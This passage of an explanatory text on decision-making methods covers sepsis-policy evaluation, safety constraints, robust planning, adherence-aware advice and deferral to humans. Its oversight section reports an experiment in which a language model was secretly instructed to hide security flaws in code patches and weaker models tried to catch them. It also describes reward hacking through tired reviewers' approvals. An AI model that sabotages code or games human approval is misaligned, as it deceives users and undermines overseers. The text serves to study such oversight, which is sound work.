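| two-hour steps | no longer statistically significant |
| equal weights for the parts of the reward | no longer statistically significant |
| hospital and unit characteristics added, Pennsylvania data | odds ratio 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of dying by a factor of about 1.46. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an effect that large. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule,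 but they are a reason to expect a smaller benefit than 19%.

### Evidence from real patients

OVISS used only existing records, but some accounts present it as stronger evidence than that. The review *Transforming sepsis management* calls it a prospective validation study in real intensive-care units. The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* makes a causal claim, although the article quotes critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah as saying that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

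Prospective evidence comes from people treated after the system was in place. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a prospective study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. TREWS predicts sepsis but does not choose treatments. Staff decided which alerts to act on, so a hidden cause could explain part of the difference even though the study was prospective.

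For learned policies, Gazi and colleagues cite several clinical trials from 2024 and 2025 in which reinforcement learning personalised health support in daily life, for instance by choosing when to send a phone message. They consider the results promising. These trials did test agents that learn how to treat people, but their success is weak evidence that such agents would work in intensive care. A badly timed message does far less harm than a wrong vasopressor dose, and the agents in these trials get feedback from many small decisions.

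For sepsis dosing, the published evidence for the AI Clinician and the OVISS rule remains retrospective. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in clinical settings.

### What an offline estimate can justify

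A good offline estimate can justify a supervised trial, but not letting the agent treat patients unsupervised. Before the trial, the hospital can run the agent and record its recommendations without showing them to anyone. This catches faults that are hidden in past data. For example, the AI Clinician's records included some laboratory values before doctors would have received them. It also shows how often the agent recommends something that doctors almost never do, and specialists can review those cases.

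In the trial, the hospital randomly chooses which patients' doctors see the advice, and the doctors can refuse it. Because the assignment is random, a hidden cause can't systematically favour one group. The hospital has to compare everyone in the two groups, including patients whose doctors refused the advice, because comparing only the patients whose doctors followed it would bring the confounding back.

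Such a trial is expensive. It needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. A hospital network could afford to test perhaps one or two policies this way, and offline evaluation can help it choose which ones.

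## Adding constraints and safety filters

A trial can reveal that a policy does harm, but a designer can also limit the harm in advance. She can cap some cost while the agent maximises its reward, or block certain actions regardless of their reward. Both methods are useful when the reward may be wrong, as with the pump whose replacement cost was entered in the model as 5 instead of 50.

### A limit on expected cost

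A constrained MDP adds a second function C(s, a), which counts something the designer wants to limit, and a threshold d:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

For the pump, let C be 1 in every week it is Failed and 0 otherwise. The rest of this example uses long-run weekly averages instead of discounted sums, because a manager thinks of downtime as a share of weeks.

A pump that runs to failure spends five weeks Good, two Worn and one Failed, so it is Failed one week in eight. Its average recorded reward is (7 × 10 − 5)/8 = 8.125. Suppose the manager allows one failed week in twenty.

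| Chance of servicing a Worn pump each week | Share of weeks Failed | Average recorded reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 8.125 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 7.75 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The policy in the middle row meets the limit exactly and has the highest recorded reward of any policy that does. It recovers three of the five points of true reward that were lost when the wrong breakdown penalty led the agent to run pumps to failure. But the agent still runs Worn pumps half the time, because the constraint doesn't correct the model's penalty of 5 for a breakdown.

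With discounting, the share of time the pump spends Failed depends on its starting state. At γ = 0.9, a new pump that runs to failure is Failed for 10% of its discounted weeks, compared with 12.5% without discounting, because it usually runs for a while before it first breaks down. If the pump starts out Failed, its first week alone is 10% of the discounted total, so no policy could meet a discounted limit of 5%.

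### Putting a price on the limit

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises R − λC, where λ is a penalty for each unit of cost. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP, so the usual methods apply. The program then adjusts the price and solves again:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − limit))

Here η is a step size. When λ is zero, the agent runs the pump to failure and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 5, a replacement costs 10 in total, and running the pump to failure and servicing it both score 7.5. When λ is above 5, the agent services every Worn pump and uses none of its allowance, so λ falls again.

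The price at which it balances, 5, is the shadow price of the limit, so allowing one more percentage point of failed weeks would raise the average recorded reward by 0.05. The manager can use this figure to check the model, because under her limit the agent in effect treats a breakdown as costing 10. If she believes a breakdown costs more than that, either the limit is too loose or the recorded cost is wrong. At the true cost of 50, the best policy has no breakdowns and the shadow price is zero.

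Rawat tried the method on a simulated factory with a discounted carbon budget of 31.35. Ordinary Q-learning earned 257.8 and emitted 99.1. With an adjustable price on carbon, Q-learning emitted 28.4 and earned 178.4, close to the maximum of 186.4 possible within the budget, as calculated by linear programming. But the price started at zero, so the budget did not constrain the agent early in training, which would be harmful in a real factory, though not in a simulator.

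### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that an MDP with constraints may not. This happens with the pump, because one of the two deterministic policies that run a Good pump breaks the limit and the other leaves the whole allowance unused.

With K limits, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. This follows from the dual of the linear programme, which has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region. Without limits, a corner uses one action in each state the agent visits, and each added limit allows one more action. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves the result for a problem with one limit, where the optimal policy mixes two deterministic policies that differ in at most one state.

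The gain from randomising can be large. In Rawat's bus-engine example with a cap on replacements, the best deterministic policy that respects the cap never replaces an engine and earns 3.45. Replacing a high-mileage engine with probability 0.41 earns 4.67.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in healthcare. The pump's manager can avoid randomising by counting how many times the pump has become Worn. If she services it at once the first two times and lets it run to failure the third time, the full cycle lasts 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 weeks, with one failed week and the same average reward of 7.75. The state then has to include the count.

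A limit on an average also permits very uneven treatment. A company with many pumps could run 40% of them to failure every time and service the rest promptly. Only 5% of all pump-weeks would be failed weeks, which meets the limit, but the customers who depend on the neglected pumps would lose one week in eight.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield checks each action separately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from two inputs. The first is a safety specification written in temporal logic, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The second is a simplified model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities.

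A program treats these inputs as a game in which the environment may choose any outcome on the list. It finds the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule, and it counts an action as safe only if every possible outcome keeps the agent in those states. This requires looking ahead. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent can still choose among the safe actions, and the shield works with any learning algorithm.

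Suppose the pump must never be in the Failed state. Running a Worn pump could cause it to fail, so the shield removes that action. Even with the wrong replacement cost, the agent then services every Worn pump and earns the full 7.5 a week. It also avoids breakdowns while it learns.

The guarantee covers only outcomes in the simplified model. If a power surge can destroy a Good pump and nobody listed that outcome, the shield doesn't protect against it. It also doesn't help if a faulty sensor reports a Worn pump as Good. But if the surge is listed, the shield never allows the pump to run, only to be serviced, however rare surges are. The designer therefore has to decide which risks are small enough to leave out.

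A shield also can't correct a reward that encourages bad behavior the specification allows. The agent that receives a bonus of 16 for each service never runs the pump, yet it satisfies this specification. A badly chosen filter can itself cause harm. For example, collision-avoidance advisories stop below a certain height, and that cutoff may have caused harm.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

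A robust MDP deals with uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The designer supplies a set of probabilities that she considers possible, and the program computes the policy with the best worst-case return. The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ min_p [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where p ranges over the set for that state and action. It is as if an opponent chose the worst probabilities after seeing the agent's action. Value iteration still works, with this minimum as an extra step.

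Suppose the replacement cost is correct at 50, but a short log from a new type of pump puts the weekly chance that a Worn one fails at 5%, and the designer can't rule out anything between 1% and 20%. Starting from Good with γ = 0.9, the two policies are worth:

| Policy | If the chance of failure is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| run to failure | 85.4 | 60.5 |
| service when Worn | 77.1 | 77.1 |

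An ordinary planner uses the 5% estimate and runs the pump. The robust planner services it, which gives up 8.3 if the estimate is right and saves 16.6 if the chance is really 20%. Servicing is the better choice only if the 20% figure is likely enough to be right, and the method doesn't use that probability.

The equation assumes that the opponent can choose separately for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. Without some restriction of this kind, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even for one fixed policy, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), so no known method is fast on every large problem. But *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that the assumption can make plans very conservative when the same underlying factors affect many transitions. For example, the designer may not know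 the vibration level at which the sensor reports a pump as Worn. If the level is low, pumps are reported as Worn sooner but then last longer, and if it is high, they are reported later and fail soon afterwards. A rectangular set lets the opponent combine early reports with quick failure, which no setting of the sensor could produce.

A robust plan can also give little protection. Rawat simulated a savings problem in which income turned out lower than the model predicted. The return worsened by 76.0% under the ordinary plan and by 71.5% under the more cautious of two robust plans, compared with 39.2% under a plan based on the true probabilities. The robust plan gave up almost no return when the model was right, so it was still worth having.

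Robust planning doesn't fix the wrong replacement cost either. With a recorded cost of 5, the agent would run Worn pumps even if they all failed within a week, because in the model a breakdown costs no more than a service. The designer would have to treat the cost as uncertain too. With a range from 5 to 50, the agent plans for the worst case of 50 and services the pump.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

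Shields and robust plans need a model of the environment, which designers of language-model agents rarely have. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that needs only scores for the actions an agent is considering. They call it Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO):

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
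2. Several overseers, which may be weaker language models, score every option.
3. For each option, the program adds up how far each overseer's score differs from that overseer's score for the default. The sum is the penalty Δ.
4. The program chooses the option with the highest U − λΔ.
5. It observes the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and updates λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the loss rate that the designer will tolerate.

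The last step is similar to the Lagrange multiplier update, but it follows every action. When α is 0.05, one full loss raises λ by as much as nineteen harmless actions lower it.

Let λ̄ be the level above which the agent always takes the default, and λ₀ the starting level. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chose, but it can be loose until the agent has taken many actions. If λ̄ is 1.5, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 0.05, the bound is 36% after 52 actions and 6.6% after 1,000.

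The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss and that the program observes each loss exactly and immediately. A bounded delay only adds to the term that shrinks as n grows. The overseers must also score every other option at least slightly differently from the default, since a harmful action with identical scores gets no penalty at any λ. They don't have to be good judges. Poor judgment raises λ and makes the agent fall back on the default more often, so the overseers' skill mainly affects how much useful work the agent does. Because the penalty counts differences in both directions, it also discourages actions that the overseers consider better than the default.

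The main experiment used 300 real software faults from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each fault, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was the default. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each instance saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

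| Rule for choosing a patch | Sabotaged patches chosen | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the overseers contributed little. A program could ignore them and choose the most thorough patch at random one time in eleven, and the default patch otherwise. It would also choose a sabotaged patch 5% of the time, and it would fix about 13.5% of the faults. CCO fixed 14.3%, only two or three more faults out of 300.

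The stronger result is that CCO adapts when the share of sabotaged patches changes. When that share jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, CCO with a 5% target let through 6.1% after the jump, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2%.

Overman and Bayati also tested CCO on two text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tracks ethical violations such as stealing and deception. With a 10% target, violations in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average game reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the average reward from 435 to 332. The language model that played the games also identified the default and counted the violations, so these figures omit any violations it failed to recognise.

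### The limits a person has to set

Someone has to choose the acceptable failure rate, because these methods cannot calculate it. Failing one week in twenty may be fine for a garden fountain but far too often for a hospital's water supply. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether it applies to the fleet as a whole or to each pump.

The choice of default needs just as much care. Sending a pump for service is cautious if there is a spare, but if it is the only pump keeping a basement dry, a week without it could cause the flood the manager wanted to prevent. The default then causes losses of its own, and CCO's guarantee no longer applies.

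Somebody must also decide which harms should have no allowance. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate and learns from losses after they happen. The designer has to forbid any action that could kill someone or require a person's approval first.

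## Advising a person who makes the final decision

When a person has to approve every action, the agent's policy takes effect only when she follows its advice. Otherwise, she does what she would have done anyway. The best policy for an agent that acts alone can therefore be bad advice for a person who follows only some of it.

Suppose the manager can run a Good pump on a high setting, which earns 13 a week instead of 10 but raises the pump's weekly chance of becoming Worn from 0.2 to 0.4. An agent that controls the pump should use the high setting and service the pump as soon as it is Worn. Now suppose the agent only advises a manager whose usual practice is to use the normal setting and run pumps to failure. Each week she follows the advice with probability θ, the adherence level. The table shows the value of a Good pump under two sets of advice, both of which include servicing a Worn pump.

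| Adherence level θ | Advice: high setting | Advice: normal setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 50% | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| 25% | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| 0% | 40.1 | 40.1 |

The high setting is worthwhile only if somebody services the pump promptly. A manager who follows half the advice wears the pump out faster and then often runs it until it fails. The agent should recommend the high setting only if she follows advice more than about 74% of the time.

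### Putting the person into the model

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, call this kind of problem an adherence-aware MDP. If π_base is the person's usual practice and π_alg is the recommended policy, the policy she actually carries out is

π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base.

The designer looks for the π_alg that gives π_eff the highest return. This reduces to an ordinary MDP in which the actions are recommendations. If usual practice assigns one action to each state, the new rewards and transition probabilities are

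R′(s, a) = θR(s, a) + (1 − θ)R(s, π_base(s))

P′(s′ | s, a) = θP(s′ | s, a) + (1 − θ)P(s′ | s, π_base(s)).

With θ = 0.5, for example, recommending service for a Worn pump earns 2.5 on average, because half the time she pays 5 for the service and the other half she earns 10 by running the pump. The next state is Good with probability 0.5, Worn with probability 0.25 and Failed with probability 0.25. Value iteration or a linear programme then finds the best single recommendation for each state.

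If the model is right, the best advice never does worse than usual practice, because the agent can always recommend usual practice. The designer doesn't need to know the adherence rate θ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest plausible θ gives the best worst-case result. If the manager's adherence could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the agent should plan for 50% and recommend the normal setting. That choice does 2.9 worse if adherence is actually 90% and 2.8 better if it is 50%.

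Adherence doesn't affect the best advice if actions don't influence the next state, as in a contextual bandit. The agent should then recommend the best immediate action, however rarely the person takes it. Adherence can affect the best advice when an action recommended now leads to a state where the person may not follow later advice.

In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) estimate θ while the agent learns. After each decision, the agent checks whether the person took the recommended action and updates its estimate, the share of advice she has followed so far. It uses this estimate to weight two future values in the Q-learning update, one for following the best advice and one for usual practice. Their convergence proof assumes that θ is constant and that usual practice is known and deterministic.

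Estimating θ is harder when the advice matches usual practice, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or would have done the same without it. A manager who has always serviced Worn pumps will always appear to follow a recommendation to service them. If the agent counts those weeks as adherence, it will overestimate θ and may recommend the high setting to someone who won't follow the rest of the plan.

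### Advice that does worse than no advice

In the pump example, even the wrong choice of setting improves on usual practice, because the person follows some of the advice to service Worn pumps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a five-state example in which advice makes things worse. In their example, the reward depends only on the current state, and every move has only one possible result.

| State | Reward per step | Usual practice | Advice |
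|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | go to 3 | go to 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | go to 5 | go to 4 |
| 3 | 0 | go to 4 | go to 5 |
| 4 | 1 | stay | stay |
| 5 | 0 | stay | stay |

With a discount factor of 0.5, reaching State 4 on the third step contributes 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.50 to the return. Usual practice takes the route 1, 3, 4 and returns 0.50. Someone who always follows the advice takes the route 1, 2, 4 and collects an extra 0.05 on the way, for a return of 0.55. At adherence level θ, the return is

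0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95).

Following the advice half the time therefore returns only 0.275. The person can end up in State 5, where the reward is zero, in two ways. She may follow the advice to State 2 and then revert to her usual practice, or ignore the advice at first and then follow it in State 3. Each happens a quarter of the time. State 2 could be a new treatment that a doctor starts on the agent's advice but then manages badly because she isn't used to prescribing it.

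Half of this loss can easily be avoided by correcting the bad advice in State 3. That advice doesn't lower the return from State 1 for someone who always follows the advice, because she never reaches State 3. Value iteration finds the best action in every state, so an agent that uses it would recommend going from State 3 to State 4. With that correction, following the advice half the time returns 0.40. This is still below 0.50 because no recommendation in State 2 can stop her from reverting. The new route is worth recommending only if θ is above 0.9.

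Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, advice that ignores partial adherence can do arbitrarily worse than usual practice. Their proof uses the same five states and lets the discount factor approach 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, usual practice returns 98 and advice followed half the time returns 49. The gap grows without limit because all the returns grow, but in this example it never exceeds half the return from usual practice.

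In their simulated machine-replacement problem, the loss from assuming perfect adherence depends on the operator's usual practice. The machine has eight conditions, from new to broken. If the operator's habit is never to repair it, advice computed for perfect adherence returns up to 13.34% less than the best advice for the actual adherence level θ, and loses nothing once θ reaches 0.88. If the operator already repairs broken machines, the largest loss is 4.01%. A designer should therefore find out what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

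Mixing can also help. If the reward in State 5 is 2 per step instead of 0, usual practice and the advice still return 0.50 and 0.55, but following the advice half the time returns 0.775. The person now makes the right move in State 2 and the agent makes the right move in State 3, but neither would reach that state alone. Mixing can help here only because both policies are suboptimal, since no mixture can beat an optimal policy. Going from State 1 to 2 to 5 every time would return 1.05.

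### Overrides in the field

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha studied merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool at a car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the study as a randomised controlled trial focused on the corporate buyers responsible for stocking. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode the tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

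The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were growing and worse on mature and declining ones, a difference the average doesn't show. A growing product has little sales history for the tool to use, while a merchant may know why customers have started buying it. The company could therefore allow overrides for growing products and restrict them for the rest. The trial didn't test that rule, but it seems better than removing the merchants' discretion altogether.

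*Automating the B2B Salesperson* supports the same conclusion. At an aluminium retailer where salespeople price each request individually, quotes for which they were shown a model's price earned 11% more profit than those in a control group. A separate calculation suggests that salespeople price unusual or complex quotes better than the model does.

An adherence-aware MDP doesn't represent this kind of knowledge, because it treats overrides as unrelated to anything the model leaves out and evaluates them using the model's own rewards and probabilities. In the earlier example of unrecorded grinding noises, half of all Worn pumps grind, and in the coming week a grinding pump fails 90% of the time and a quiet one 10%. Suppose that each week's noise is a new sign of that week's risk, and that the manager services the grinding pumps but overrides the advice for the quiet ones. She ignores half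 of all service advice, but a Good pump is worth 76.6, compared with 62.0 if she ignored half at random. If the noise predicted failure perfectly, her overrides would raise the value to 81.5, above the 77.1 from following every recommendation.

The adherence level is 50% in all three cases. A designer who sees only that number can't tell a careless manager from a well-informed one, so the system should ask for a reason when a manager overrides it. If managers often cite noise, the designer should add noise as a state variable.

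### Following wrong advice

People can also follow advice they should have rejected. For example, if the replacement cost is wrongly recorded as 5, the agent recommends running every pump to failure. If the manager would otherwise service Worn pumps, always following the agent reduces the value of a Good pump from 77.1 to 40.1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that raising adherence is always beneficial, but they assume the agent's model is correct.

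Following more of the advice is therefore a poor goal in itself. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations between two actions, and 90 are right. One manager follows 80 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, so she makes 90 correct decisions. Another follows 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so he makes 74. Both have an adherence level of 80%, so the designer needs to measure separately how often each manager follows right and wrong advice.

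*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews several reasons why people follow wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Studies have also found that people take fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents often treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

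Explanations may not solve this. Mitchell and colleagues note that an explanation can be wrong and can act as another anchor. An explanation is most useful if the person can check it against something the agent didn't supply. If the agent's explanation says that the pump's vibration is normal, a manager learns more by putting her hand on the pump than by reading a longer explanation.

How readily a person should follow advice also depends on how much time they have to check it. Pilots learn to obey collision-avoidance advisories at once because they have no time to investigate, whereas a maintenance manager usually has time to inspect the pump.

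### Whether supervising an agent weakens judgement

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

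The argument combines two effects. Within a working day, people who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Over a longer period, people who no longer do the work lose the skill they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. A break can help with fatigue but won't restore a skill someone hasn't used for a year.

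Their evidence for fatigue and loss of skill comes from reviews of earlier research, interviews and self-reports, and they report no experiment of their own. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That is weak evidence about supervision, because the study didn't measure whether those people got worse at catching an agent's mistakes. A better test would be to randomly assign experienced staff to work with or without an agent for some months, then compare how many planted errors each group finds. Long experience with a tool need not make people compliant, since the merchants overrode theirs most of the time.

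A designer can model loss of skill by including the person's skill in the state. Suppose 5% of the agent's recommendations are wrong, and following a wrong one reduces the reward by 50. A manager in practice catches 80% of the errors, and one out of practice catches 20%, so the expected loss per recommendation is 0.5 with practice and 2.0 without. Suppose also that making one decision in ten without the agent keeps her in practice, and that each unaided decision reduces the reward by 5 because the results are poorer. Over ten decisions, her expected loss is 9 × 0.5 + 5 = 9.5, compared with 20 if she always uses the agent and is out of practice.

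An agent whose state leaves out her skill would never recommend an unaided decision, because each one gives a lower immediate reward. This is the same kind of mistake as running a Worn pump for this week's 10. The figures are assumptions, and someone would have to measure how quickly her skill fades before choosing one unaided decision in ten over one in fifty.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger if developers train agents on people's approvals. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, the developer's system records a success, and training then favours plans that are confident and easy to skim. Later reviewers then have even less reason to look closely. This is a form of reward hacking in which approval is the proxy. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

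They propose many remedies, including these:

- The person records her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring.
- The organisation plants known errors in the agent's output and checks whether the reviewer catches them. If she misses them, she gets a break, a change of task or retraining.
- Staff regularly do the underlying work without the agent.
- The reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from approving the output, and her targets don't reward speed.

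Planted errors are probably the most useful of these, because they directly measure how well a person catches wrong advice. A falling rate of disagreement is ambiguous, since the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to the measures used. People may also dislike tools that make them think harder, even when those tools reduce overreliance.

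Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to take longer, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Another objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that organisations need capable reviewers now.

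### Choosing when to speak and what to say

If the person's attention is limited, the agent should save its advice for decisions where it makes a difference. The designer can add "say nothing" to the list of recommendations and subtract a small penalty from the reward for every message. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the manager follows 90% of advice. Advising her to service a Worn pump gains far more than 1, because her usual practice is to run it to failure. Advising her to use the high setting on a Good pump, instead of her usual normal setting, gains only about 0.3, so the agent should send a message only when the pump is Worn. The designer has to choose the penalty, which should reflect the attention a message takes from other work.

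Among the related methods that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, Jacq and colleagues' "lazy" MDPs learn which states to act in as well as what to do there. Bastani and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find tips, which are small changes to what people already do, on the idea that people are more likely to adopt a small change than an unfamiliar policy. They tested these tips in a controlled experiment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that these methods assume people will follow simple advice perfectly. An adherence-aware model can instead give each recommendation its own adherence level, so that a modest improvement people usually accept can be better than a large one they usually refuse.

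Advice can also change later adherence, but a constant θ does not model this. If the manager services every Worn pump on the agent's advice, she never finds out which would have failed, and she may decide the warnings were needless. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical study in which even a rational person may keep overruling a good machine, because she learns how accurate it is only in the cases where she acts. A designer could add the manager's recent experience to the state, but would need data on how that experience changes her behaviour.

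In its warehouses, Alibaba tested packing advice that was adjusted for workers' likely overrides. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the packing algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some workers had information that the algorithm lacked. For example, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that it ignored whether an item could be folded or compressed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Other workers were unable or unwilling to carry out a complicated packing plan and switched to a larger box.

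Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, workers moved 23.8% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. The random assignment makes this good evidence that anticipating overrides can improve advice.

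The predictions were rough, since workers under the old algorithm did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm prescribes a larger box for all of them, Alibaba uses extra cardboard on many packages that would have fitted the original box. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a box compared with a few seconds of a packer's time.

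## Deciding when the agent should ask a person

An agent can make most decisions itself and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. This saves the person's attention for cases where her knowledge matters, but the agent needs a rule for recognising those cases.

### What an answer is worth

One rule treats asking as an action with a penalty. The agent should ask if the answer is expected to raise the return by more than that penalty.

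Take the pump with the unreliable alarm, where b is the agent's belief that the pump is Worn. An inspector can find out its true condition for a fee of 2. Suppose everybody learns the condition before next week's decision anyway, so the answer affects only this week's action. With the optimal values from the known model, the options are worth:

- run: 77.1 − 29.4b
- service: 64.4
- ask, then run a Good pump or service a Worn one: 77.1 − 12.7b − 2

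Without an inspector, the agent switches from running to servicing at the earlier threshold of b = 0.43. Below 0.43, an answer is worth 16.7b before subtracting the fee, because it may stop the agent from running a Worn pump. Above 0.43, it is worth 12.7(1 − b), because it may prevent a needless service. The agent should ask when the answer is worth more than the fee, which is when b is between about 0.12 and 0.84.

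If an alarm sounds one week after the pump was known to be Good, the belief rises to 0.67 and an answer is worth 4.2, so the agent asks. If that week passes without an alarm, the belief is 0.05 and an answer is worth 0.9, so the agent runs the pump without asking. After two alarms in a row, the belief is 0.92 and an answer is worth 1.0, so the agent books the service without asking. An answer is never worth more than 7.2, so the agent would never ask an inspector who charged 8.

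Inspectors also make mistakes. If this one is right 90% of the time, her answer after a first alarm is worth 2.7, which still covers the fee. If she is right 80% of the time, it is worth 1.2, and the agent does better to book the service. The break-even accuracy is about 85%. (If nobody learned the condition the following week, an answer could improve several decisions and would usually be worth more.)

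### Learning when to defer

Designers seldom know how accurate an expert is on each kind of case, so they estimate it from records. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard one-shot method, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020. A program either classifies a case, for instance as Good or Worn, or passes it to an expert. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert charges nothing, the best rule is to defer when

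P(the expert is right | this case) ≥ P(the program's most probable answer is right | this case).

A program that is only 60% sure of its answer should keep the case if the expert is right about such cases 55% of the time. To learn when to defer, the program treats "defer" as an extra answer, and training raises the score of that answer on past cases that the expert got right.

This method ignores what happens later. Suppose an agent always runs Worn pumps, the manager always services them, and each handover reduces the reward by 2. If only this week's reward counts, the agent should never hand over a Worn pump. But starting from Worn, the long-run value is 59.7 if the agent hands over every Worn pump immediately, compared with 44.3 if it runs the pump for one more week and hands over Worn pumps after that.

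Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, base their rule on this comparison between deferring now and deferring later. They start with a fixed machine policy and records of an expert's decisions. At each step the program estimates the value of letting the expert decide now and the value of letting the machine decide now, allowing in both cases for later deferrals. It defers if

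P(value with the machine now < value with the expert now − c) > τ,

where c is the cost of deferring and τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. The probability reflects uncertainty about the model. The program draws many sets of transition probabilities that fit the records and counts how often deferring now comes out ahead. It works backwards from the last step, so it already has a rule for later deferrals when it considers earlier ones.

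| Estimated value | Invented example | Diabetes simulator | HIV records, first study | HIV records, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| better of two one-shot methods | 6.4 | 35.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| sequential deferral | 8.0 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| share of steps deferred by the sequential method | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |

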